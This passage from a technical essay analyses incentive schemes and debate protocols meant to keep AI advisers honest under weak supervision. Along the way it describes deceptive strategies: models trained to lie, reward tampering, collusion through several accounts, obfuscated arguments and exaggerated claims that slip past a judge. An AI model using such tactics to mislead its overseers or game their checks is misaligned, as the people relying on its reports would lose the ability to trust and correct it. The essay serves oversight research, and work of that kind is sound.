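| 5 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

With three or five advisers, the shared record might do better than the leave-one-out label, although its column gives an upper limit that a particular payment rule may not reach. From seven advisers onwards, the leave-one-out label is certainly better, and its margin approaches 0.40 as the crowd grows.

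Della Penna's comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't establish his claim that the improvement comes from "the removal of the paid report from its own answer key." The leave-one-out payment removes the adviser's report from the label, but it also compares that report with the label, whereas the shared-record payments ignore what the individual adviser said. Suppose instead that the company publishes the majority of all five reports and pays each adviser 1 for matching it. An honest adviser matches 74.6% of the time and a contrary one 51.9%. The margin is 0.23, the same as with the leave-one-out label, even though each adviser's vote counts towards its own label.

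The same equality holds for any odd number of advisers. An adviser's own vote settles ties among the others in its favour whether it is honest or not, so its influence is equal in both cases, which is the harmless situation described in the first section. The margin remains because each adviser's pay depends on its own report. Leaving that report out of the label matters when a false report moves the label further than a true one, as a persuasive essay might when a model judge has to summarise the majority view.

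### Peer prediction on language models

Peer prediction pays for information instead of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted an existing scheme to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which the paper calls the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert has just read, the source, earns

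log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The expert earns its own logarithmic score for predicting answers well, so it has a reason to state its probabilities honestly. It doesn't have to know which answer is right.

This restores the incentive to report honestly when only 10% of changes are faulty, but the incentive is small. An expert who knows the odds expects any honest reviewer to say "faulty" 34% of the time. The expert raises that figure to 38% after reading one report of "faulty" and lowers it to 32% after reading one of "fine". A reviewer whose impression is "faulty" then earns about 0.004 on average for saying so and loses about 0.005 for saying "fine". Payments for a report of "faulty" span a range of 0.18, so the previous section's condition guarantees honesty only if leakage stays below about 2.4 percentage points.

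Qiu and colleagues state that honest answering is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem, which shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium in large, diverse groups whose beliefs differ by a limited amount. The groups may have to be very large. With four possible answers and both of the theorem's measures of variation equal to 1, the formula requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to ensure with 95% confidence that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

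The experiments used far smaller groups. In the training study, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct quality ratings did. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

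They also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

These results are encouraging, but the deceivers were easy opponents in one respect, because they were prompted to give false answers and hadn't learned which ones would score well. The training study fixed its pairs of answers in advance, so the model couldn't search for ways to fool the expert. Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness to optimisation pressure, but a run that kept generating and scoring new answers would test that much better.

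The published pseudocode also allows the same participant to be both source and target in one round. An expert that has just read an answer can predict it perfectly, so such a round rewards a participant for saying something surprising. Anyone implementing the scheme should exclude those rounds.

### A market settled by its last forecast

Peer prediction compares reports but doesn't combine them into one estimate. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do both with a market that never needs to observe the truth:

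1. Reporters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds its own private information and states a probability.
2. After every forecast the market closes with a fixed probability α, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last forecast, r, becomes the label for everyone who reported at least k places earlier.
4. Each of those reporters earns r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)), where q is its own forecast and q′ is the one before it.
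5. The last k reporters receive a flat fee.

The payment in the fourth step is the difference between two cross-entropies, which measure how badly each forecast fits the label. A reporter who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if it closes at 80% and loses 0.26 if it closes at 30%.

Unlike a leave-one-out label, the closing forecast depends on an earlier reporter's own forecast, because the last reporter has read it. This gives the earlier reporter a reason to exaggerate. If the last reporter knew nothing new and copied the forecast before it, moving the market from 50% to 70% would earn 0.08, while moving it to 99% would earn 0.64. Hiding the forecast from the last reporter doesn't solve the problem, because the earlier reporter then has a reason to shade its forecast towards what an uninformed person would believe.

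Srinivasan and colleagues give the last reporter so much additional information that one earlier forecast hardly matters. By their theorem, if every reporter has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, k = 6 makes honesty strictly the best choice. Such a small k is enough because a reporter with only two possible signals has only one credible lie, which is a large one. A reporter's influence can still create a gap between its own belief and the closing forecast it expects, and that gap is guaranteed to be below one percentage point only once k reaches 45. Reporters with finer information can tell smaller lies, so they need a larger k.

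To score about twenty reporters with k = 6, the designer would set α to 1/26. The market would then have 26 reporters on average, and each would have a 79% chance of earning a score instead of the flat fee.

The honest equilibrium is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, meaning that honesty is each reporter's best choice at its turn, given the belief that earlier reporters were honest and later ones will be. Reporters who all repeat the same forecast earn nothing, because none of them improves on the one before. This removes the main reason to play the lazy equilibrium that made simple matching fail. Reporters could still all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" in equilibrium, but they would need some coordination to get there. A designer with k trusted reporters can put them at the end.

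The proof assumes that reporters are rational and risk-neutral, share the same prior beliefs, and receive signals that are independent given the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Agreeing on something other than the truth

The theorem of Qiu and colleagues rules out any equilibrium that pays more than honesty, but it assumes that each participant has only one piece of private information, its own answer. Real reviewers know other things that they could report instead. Suppose half of all code changes are long, and everyone can see which. If all the reviewers say "faulty" for long changes and "fine" for short ones, their reports predict one another perfectly. Once the expert has learned this convention, each report earns 0.69 under the logarithmic payment. Honest reports that are right 70% of the time would earn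 0.013 if faulty and fine changes were equally common. One reason to keep the expert fixed is that it won't learn the convention without retraining. Auditing a few cases would also expose reports that are unrelated to the truth.

Reviewers can make the same errors without colluding. Five copies of one model that make identical mistakes always match one another, so each earns the full payment for honesty even though the label is wrong 30% of the time. The earlier finding that copies of a small judge model mostly made the same mistakes suggests that this is plausible. Under simple matching, a reviewer that notices the shared mistake also loses money by pointing it out.

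Peer prediction is a partial answer because, as Qiu and colleagues argue, someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a better-informed answer can help the expert predict the worse ones. This works only if the expert can make that inference. Using different models is a more direct remedy, if their training hasn't given them the same blind spots. Variety matters most in the self-resolving market, because fifty later reporters who share one signal provide no more information than one of them.

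Advisers can also collude. The honesty theorems cover one adviser deviating alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Random matching and large reference groups make collusion harder for separate people to arrange, but they offer little protection against one owner with several accounts. Della Penna acknowledges that leaving out a nominal identity does not work in that case.

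The protection weakens as the owner adds accounts. Suppose an owner knows the truth about a change and controls some of the five reviewers in the matching scheme, while the others are honest and right 70% of the time. With one account, telling the truth earns the owner 0.57 more than lying, on average. If all the owner's accounts report the same thing, the advantage per account falls to 0.44 with two accounts, 0.20 with three and zero with four. With four, the owner's other accounts decide every label, so even a tiny outside interest makes lying worthwhile. The company has to verify who owns each account before it counts reports as independent.

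Mixing peer reports with tests and audits can make a label more informative, but the adviser may still influence the combined label even if each source looks unaffected on its own. In Della Penna's example, the first source is a fair coin toss, and the second copies the toss if the adviser is honest and reverses it if the adviser deviates. Comparing the two reveals the deviation every time, but auditing them separately would miss it because each looks like a fair coin whatever the adviser does.

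### Predicting the judge's later belief

In Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making*, the label is what a human judge believes after hearing every relevant argument. That judge knows more than one who has heard only a few, just as the last forecaster in a self-resolving market knows more than the earlier ones. One model, the market maker, predicts what the judge will believe about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the trader, then writes whatever will move the judge's belief furthest from that prediction. The market maker updates its prediction, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. The developer keeps the market maker and discards the trader.

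Suppose the market maker predicts that the human will end up 60% confident that a code change is safe. If the trader knows of a bug that would lower the human's confidence to 10%, it earns a reward for pointing out the bug. If the market maker already predicts 10%, the trader gains nothing by pointing out the bug. In the honest equilibrium, the market maker's prediction accounts for every argument the trader could make.

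Both models must be *myopic*, meaning they optimize only for the current step. A trader that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward over time. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which proposes market making among language-model agents, argues that agents without access to past information cannot carry out long-term manipulation. However, a trader without that access can still make a misleading argument in the current step.

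A more basic limitation of the label is that market making rewards accurate predictions of what the human will believe, so any false belief that survives every argument is scored as correct. Hubinger recognises that the human may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the trader question and inspect earlier versions of itself will expose lies. The prediction would also never settle if some argument could change the human's mind whatever they currently believed.

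### Feedback that the answer cannot reach

A market maker's prediction could also change what the human thinks, so Hubinger wants it to behave like a counterfactual oracle, an AI system that answers as though nobody will read its answer. The design comes from Stuart Armstrong's work. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an oracle that can receive reward only when its output is never read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate subsystem occasionally triggers an erasure, which hides the answer from the users. Because the oracle is rewarded only after an erasure and cannot tell when one will happen, its best answer is always the one that would be accurate if nobody saw it.

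Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast, and a published forecast of 95% would cause a run that raises the chance to 95%. Under an ordinary Brier score, the 95% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0475, while a published forecast of 10% that doesn't change the bank's chances has an expected penalty of 0.09. On an erased occasion the 95% forecast can't cause a run, so its expected penalty is 0.81.

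The method has two drawbacks. First, the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer, which may differ from the one in which people act on it. That can be useful for warnings, because a correct warning ought to prompt people to prevent the harm. Second, the reward may be too small to outweigh the oracle's outside interests. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the average reward at stake is only 1% of the nominal amount, while the oracle can steer decisions the other 99% of the time. The designer can make up for this by raising the reward a hundredfold or more, because the oracle cannot influence the label.

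The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having the system plan with a model of a world in which erasures happen. Users can then read every answer, but an answer's quality depends on how accurately the model represents a world they never observe.

Decoupled approval applies a similar separation to training by collecting feedback on a randomly sampled query action instead of the action taken. Suppose an honest evaluator gives a helpful action 0.6 and a tampering action 0.2, but tampering adds 1 to whatever feedback the evaluator gives at that moment. In ordinary training, tampering receives 1.2 and the helpful action 0.6, so training favors tampering. With decoupling, the bonus goes to whichever action the agent asked about. If the agent tampers 10% of the time, both averages rise by 0.1, to 0.7 for the helpful action and 0.3 for tampering, so the original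 gap of 0.4 remains.

That calculation assumes that tampering raises all feedback equally. If it raised only the feedback on tampering itself, the average feedback for tampering would be 0.2 plus the fraction of the time the agent tampers. An agent that rarely tampered would learn to stop, but one that already tampered more than 40% of the time would learn to tamper more. According to *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a practical advantage of the method is that it fits into standard deep reinforcement learning without needing accurate estimates of uncertainty.

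Erasure and decoupling also need a source for the correct answer. A bank failure provides one because it becomes public, but no comparable event shows whether a long proof is sound. Hiding the AI system's answer then leaves the judge to evaluate the proof unaided, with any bias the judge already had.

### When the advice decides which outcome anyone sees

Even when the label is a real outcome, an adviser scored only on the chosen option can gain by understating the better option's chance of success, as the earlier example of two projects showed. To compare the remedies, suppose that option A succeeds with chance 0.5 and option B with chance 0.1. If the adviser forecasts both honestly, the client picks A and the adviser's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the adviser claims that A has only a 5% chance but forecasts B honestly at 10%, the client picks B and the expected score is −0.09. The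 false forecast raises the adviser's expected score by 0.16 and lowers the client's chance of success by 40 percentage points.

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result applies to symmetric scoring rules. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so an accurate 10% forecast earns as much on average as an accurate 90% one. Such a rule pays an honest forecaster least at 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. If one option has an even chance of success and another is almost certain to fail, the adviser therefore prefers the client to choose the one that is almost certain to fail.

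With a single adviser, an asymmetric rule can correct this preference. If the client adds 1 to the Brier score whenever the chosen option succeeds, an adviser that honestly forecasts p earns p² on average. That is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B, so the adviser wants the client to choose A. But as long as its forecast for B stays below its forecast for A, it still has no reason to forecast B accurately.

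The bonus stops working in a market that pays each adviser for improving on the previous forecast, because the bonus cancels out when one forecast's score is subtracted from the other's. Suppose the market correctly puts A at 50% but puts B at 5%. Correcting B to 10% earns nothing while the client chooses A. An adviser who also lowers A to 8% gets the client to choose B and earns 0.0025 for correcting B.

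Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that an adviser has a strict incentive to be truthful about every option only if the client gives every option some chance of being chosen. The client can then divide each score by the probability of choosing that option, so that rarely chosen options count for more when chosen. Suppose the client takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. Honest forecasts earn −0.34 on average, which is the sum of the average scores for A and B. Claiming 5% for A lowers that to −0.54, whichever option the client then favours.

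Randomising lowers the client's chance of success from 50% to 46%. Choosing B only 1% of the time would reduce the loss to 0.4 percentage points, but the client would then have to multiply B's score by 100, which makes the payment 100 times as sensitive to any influence over B's label. The client would make fewer bad decisions but rely more heavily on the label being free of influence. Randomising also helps the client learn what its choice causes. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a market might correctly predict higher mortality with a health measure that works, because governments adopt it only when mortality is already high.

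Boutilier's compensation rules (2011) deal with an adviser who cares which decision the client makes. The client designs the payment so that the payment and the adviser's outside benefit together form a proper score. If a vendor gains 0.3 whenever the client picks A, the client deducts 0.3 from the payment when it picks A. If the client believes the gain is only 0.2, the vendor still gains 0.1 from A, so how well the method works depends on how well the client knows what the adviser wants.

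Hudson's joint scoring rules (2024) let the client choose without randomising by making two advisers compete. Each adviser forecasts both options and earns its own score minus the other's. Suppose both know the true chances. If one talks the client into choosing B, both have forecast B accurately, so the difference is zero and the gain of 0.16 disappears. If the client picks A anyway, the adviser who claimed 5% loses 0.20 to its honest rival. Neither adviser can profit by steering the client towards a more predictable option.

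That argument depends on the two advisers knowing the same things. Suppose both forecast A accurately, but the rival honestly believes that B has a 30% chance while the other adviser knows that the chance is 10%. The better-informed adviser then earns 0.04 on average if the client chooses B and nothing if the client chooses A, so it has a reason to steer the client towards whatever its rival understands least.

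## Debate theorems that treat the judge as fixed

Hiding an AI system's answer keeps it from affecting the label, but the judge must then check a long proof alone. In debate, the advisers help by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until only a small question is left for the judge to answer. The theorems assume that the advisers can influence which question the judge gets but not how the judge answers it.

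### Human judgment as an oracle

In complexity theory, an *oracle* is a black box that answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. Here it stands for human judgment on small questions, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Its answer depends only on the question, so it stays the same no matter who argues or how well. In the notation of the first section, the judge alone is right with probability p = 1 on each small question, and neither a true pitch nor a false one changes that.

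The debaters can consult the oracle too. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that a debater predicts what a person would say, whereas the judge asks a real person. Only the judge's questions therefore take up human time. The theorems assume that the debaters' predictions are accurate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may attribute too much power to the debaters.

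The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier can check a vast computation by questioning a single all-powerful prover. The theorem fails when the computation may include calls to the oracle, because nobody can look inside it. Debate avoids this problem by having two provers compete.

### Halving a claim until the judge can check it

The first debate theorem, by Irving and colleagues, uses a polynomial-time algorithm as the judge. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system can show it a solution, it can also answer those in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If one debater, Alice, makes a statement x and the other, Bob, replies with y, Alice can win when there is some x that the judge accepts after every possible y. Each further statement adds another "some" or "every". With polynomially many statements, debate can answer the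 questions in PSPACE, the class that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how the game works. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half again, and after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. For numbers up to 64 bits long, the range contains about 18 quintillion numbers, and 64 splits are enough.

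The debater with the right answer can win no matter what the opponent does. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. He can, because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

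*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but Alice claims it is. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. To pick a false claim reliably, Bob would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows how to do that efficiently. He can only guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks into smaller ones.

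Barnes and Christiano doubt that a number like this would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They saw no similar way to expose the physics arguments, which follow a general method. The dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that would support the wrong answer, makes sure it has about an even chance of being true, and asserts it. After ten independent sub-claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly includes a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one it is.

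Obfuscation leaves the honest debater little to gain from telling the truth. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge checks one step at random. The false argument wins 99.9% of the time and a true argument of the same length always wins, so the truthful margin is 0.001. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which have proofs short enough to write out and check with a randomised algorithm.

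They also found that paying debaters for winning can reward dishonesty. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. They replaced the reward for winning with a logarithmic score, under which the honest debater earns about 0.09 more on average. This makes debaters report their probabilities honestly, but it doesn't help an honest debater find a hidden error.

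### Writing out every step

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument. Suppose she has drafted a long contract and claims that every passage is correct. She writes down each step of her reasoning and its result. Bob checks the steps one at a time and names one he believes is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob no longer has to guess, because he can check whether each step follows from results already on the page.

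The method is called *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the human judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The theorem covers any problem that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time with the help of human answers. If one debater also proposes the solution, it covers problems whose solutions people could verify given enough time. If the oracle that represents human judgment always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins.

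People disagree, so a second version uses an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning. She excludes one study and says that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version also limits how strongly the conclusion may depend on the raters, because tiny errors at each step could otherwise add up over a long argument. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of reaching the final conclusion must change by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. Under these conditions, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repetition can raise that probability.

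The number of judgments is constant but can be very large. With K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million samples of the disputed answer. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but the published rules require testing whether Alice's probability is off by 1/600, and reliably detecting a difference that small takes hundreds of thousands of judgments.

The tolerance also lets Alice communicate something besides her answer, because she can shift each probability slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues show that the information she reveals this way about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

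The main burden is the amount Alice has to write. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that people could check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own computation is short. For instance, a programmer would have to document why every part of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### How little the judge has to read

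Dividing the work this way also sharply reduces how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a judge must read from the question and the debate. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number and Alice's bits for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

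Their main theorem shows that the problems a judge can decide with a number of readings proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed, polynomial-length piece of advice for each question length. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n readings. Each reading can determine where the judge looks next, so with ℓ readings the judge could reach at most 2^ℓ different places, which must include every bit that matters.

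A question of a million bits needs at least around 20 readings if every bit matters. The guaranteed maximum depends on the size of the circuit needed to judge the debate in the ordinary way, and is about 63 for a circuit of size n³. The paper's conclusion that around 20 readings are enough, however hard the problem, is therefore too optimistic, although 63 is still very few. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters, as in 2018, so a bounded Bob might again be unable to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open both this case and how much extra work questions about human values would add.

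### Betting on where the error lies

*Prover-estimator debate* doesn't require Bob to find the error. The main theorem in the 2025 preprint that introduced it contained a mistake in how stability was defined. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake and became coauthors of the July 2026 version described here.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
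2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice named the direction of the error correctly, she earns an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Alice chooses a sub-claim for the next round. At the end, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates as the standard of comparison.

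Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Suppose Alice presents ten steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each step a 90% chance of being right and still be certain that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever step Alice picks will probably be right, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error falls to about one point. She earns very little because she can't find a probability that is badly wrong.

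An honest Alice can face the same difficulty. If her conclusion needs all ten steps and all ten are right, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates, and she can never show an error of more than ten points. The protocol therefore protects only *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice's eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

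For a debate d levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice with a stable argument an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost all questions. If she knows the answers and has stable arguments on nearly all questions, and training reaches the intended equilibrium, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, for a chosen ε. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones in two ways. It holds on average over the questions, so Alice may still gain by lying on a particular question. It also concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob replies to it. Bob can beat any dishonest strategy of Alice's on average, but the strategy he needs may depend on hers.

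The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the true answers throughout. It therefore proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Experiments described later have tried to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it grows with 2^(3q). For q = 10, ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁹, before multiplying by the length of the question and an unstated constant. A trained Bob might need far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one that anyone could run in practice.

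### Testing an argument's sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen (2026), covers the same stable problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Bob now works out how many of Alice's answers would have to be wrong for her conclusion to fail, and then picks one of them at random, rather than estimating anything.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the 90 published papers on the subject support it. She says that 60 of them do. If the claim fails this test, at most 45 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 15 of the 60. Bob, who has read none of the papers, picks one of the 60 at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

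His chances are much worse if Alice claims only a bare majority, because a single lie could then be decisive. They are worst when the conclusion requires every sub-claim to be true, as in a mathematical proof.

| Alice's argument | Fewest lies if her conclusion is false | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that one pick finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 90 of 90 papers support | 45 | 2 | 1/2 |
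| Majority rule, 60 of 90 support | 15 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Majority rule, 50 of 90 support | 5 | 10 | 1/10 |
| Majority rule, 46 of 90 support | 1 | 46 | 1/46 |
| All 90 sub-claims must be true | 1 | 90 | 1/90 |

The debaters and the judge agree beforehand on a rule for combining sub-claims, a limit on ρ and a number of levels d. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers must imply the claim under the agreed rule, or she loses.
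2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation. Alice must defend her answer to it at the next level.
4. After d levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the human's.

The limit on sensitivity forces Alice to argue from evidence that can survive a few mistakes. This is reasonable when each piece of evidence depends on fuzzy human judgment, but it excludes ordinary proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can verify and use debate for the rest.

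### Fractional block sensitivity

The table's ρ has a general definition that works for any rule of combination. Call a set of sub-claims *overturning* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Now give each sub-claim a weight so that every overturning set weighs at least 1 in total. The *fractional block sensitivity* ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this. As a linear program, with a weight tᵢ for each sub-claim i:

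minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every overturning set B.

In the example, each of the 60 supposedly supporting papers gets a weight of 1/15 and the other 30 get none. Every overturning set contains at least 15 of the 60, so it weighs at least 1, and the total weight is 60/15 = 4. Bob draws each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ, which is 1/60 for each of the 60 papers.

The paper defines ρ through the equivalent *dual* program, which puts the weights on the overturning sets instead:

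maximise Σ w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

Both programs always have the same optimum. Here, spreading a total weight of 4 evenly over all sets of 15 supporting papers puts exactly 1 on each paper, because each paper is in a quarter of the sets. Bob can use the second program to support an objection. If he produces weights that satisfy its constraints and total more than the limit, anyone can check that Alice's split is too sensitive.

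Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote because all the supporting papers are alike. An irregular rule with q sub-claims can have nearly 2^q overturning sets, so writing out the whole program is practical only when q is small.

### Why a lie loses with chance at least 1/ρ^d

From here on, ρ also stands for the agreed limit. Suppose Alice's claim at some level is false, and her split passes both checks.

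1. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly. Reversing her answers to these makes every answer correct, and correct answers imply the correct conclusion, which isn't hers. So B is an overturning set.
2. B therefore weighs at least 1, while all the sub-claims together weigh at most ρ. Bob draws one from B with probability of at least 1/ρ.
3. If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, and the argument starts again from the first step.

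After d levels, the chance that she is defending a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. In that case, the human judges the answer false and she loses. If she fails a check before that, she loses sooner.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice loses a debate with probability at least 1/64 if she is lying. If she has to win 293 independent debates in a row, a lie is caught with probability above 99%, and an honest Alice still wins them all. A full check of the same argument, with 90 sub-claims at each split, would take 729,000 judgments. If every sub-claim had to be true, ρ would be 90 and random picks would save no judgments. With ten levels and ρ = 4, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to about one in a million.

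Bob's task is much easier than in the 2018 protocol, where he had to know which sub-claim was false. Now he only needs to understand the argument's structure. An honest Alice must be able to find splits within the limit and answer every sub-claim in them correctly.

### The matching lower bound

The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better with the same kind of argument. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when Alice's answers are correct, and every final sub-claim depends on a different oracle question. Suppose also that the judge sees the complete tree of sub-claims and has Bob's honest help. If the two of them consult the oracle at most m times, some other set of oracle answers reverses the truth of the original claim but changes the chance that they accept it by at most m/ρ^d.

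The majority vote shows why. Suppose 60 of the 90 papers support the claim, and compare this with a world in which 15 of those 60 don't. If the judge may consult the oracle about only one paper, some group of 15 has at most a 1/4 chance of including that paper. If those 15 are the papers that differ, the judge will usually see the same thing in both worlds. Each further level multiplies the chance of checking a paper that differs by another 1/ρ.

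To be right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds, a judge therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d consultations. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is 52. The count includes Bob's predictions of human answers, so it doesn't conflict with the doubly-efficient protocol, in which the judge asks very little but the debaters go through the whole argument. The result applies only to a black-box oracle, and the paper concludes that further progress requires relaxing that assumption.

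### What "dominant strategy" means here

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice, this matches the usual definition when she can find an argument for the true answer that stays within the sensitivity limit. She then wins with certainty whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better. Lying can do equally well in some cases, for example against a Bob who always picks the wrong sub-claims.

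The term applies more loosely to Bob, because if he knows which of Alice's answers is false, he does better to choose it than to draw at random. The theorem guarantees that his random draws catch a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. After enough repetitions, he almost certainly wins against any false claim, so knowing more could hardly improve his result. Neither debater has to guess the other's strategy, and the guarantee holds on each question separately, which the prover-estimator theorem doesn't offer.

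Alice loses her guarantee when the true count only narrowly supports her claim. Suppose exactly 50 of the 90 papers support the assumption and the limit on ρ is 4. Her claim is true, but an accurate count has a sensitivity of 10, so she loses at once. If she says that 60 papers support it, the split is within the limit. In a debate with one level, Bob then has a one-in-six chance of picking one of the ten false supporters, so the exaggerated count wins five times out of six, while the accurate count never wins. Repeating the debate would also catch the exaggeration, but the accurate count would still lose. For it to win, the designer would have to raise the limit to 10 and pay for more debates. Otherwise, Alice would have to find a less sensitive argument.

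Even for sturdy arguments, the theorem relies on an oracle that is always correct and that Alice can't influence. If a false answer reaches the bottom level, Alice loses only because the oracle judges it correctly, regardless of how she worded it or what she said earlier. The proof doesn't cover a judge who makes mistakes on the final sub-claim or whom Alice can persuade. The theorem also leaves little room for judge error in a single debate, since with ρ = 4 and three levels it guarantees a truthful margin of only 1/64.

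## Debate when the judge errs or is swayed

Real judges make mistakes, and what they have just read can make mistakes more likely. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doesn't analyze how such mistakes affect its guarantee, but its proof needs only a small change to account for them.

### How much error the last judgment can contain

Suppose the final judgment is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever the debaters said. As in the original protocol, Alice splits her claim d times, and each split has sensitivity at most ρ.

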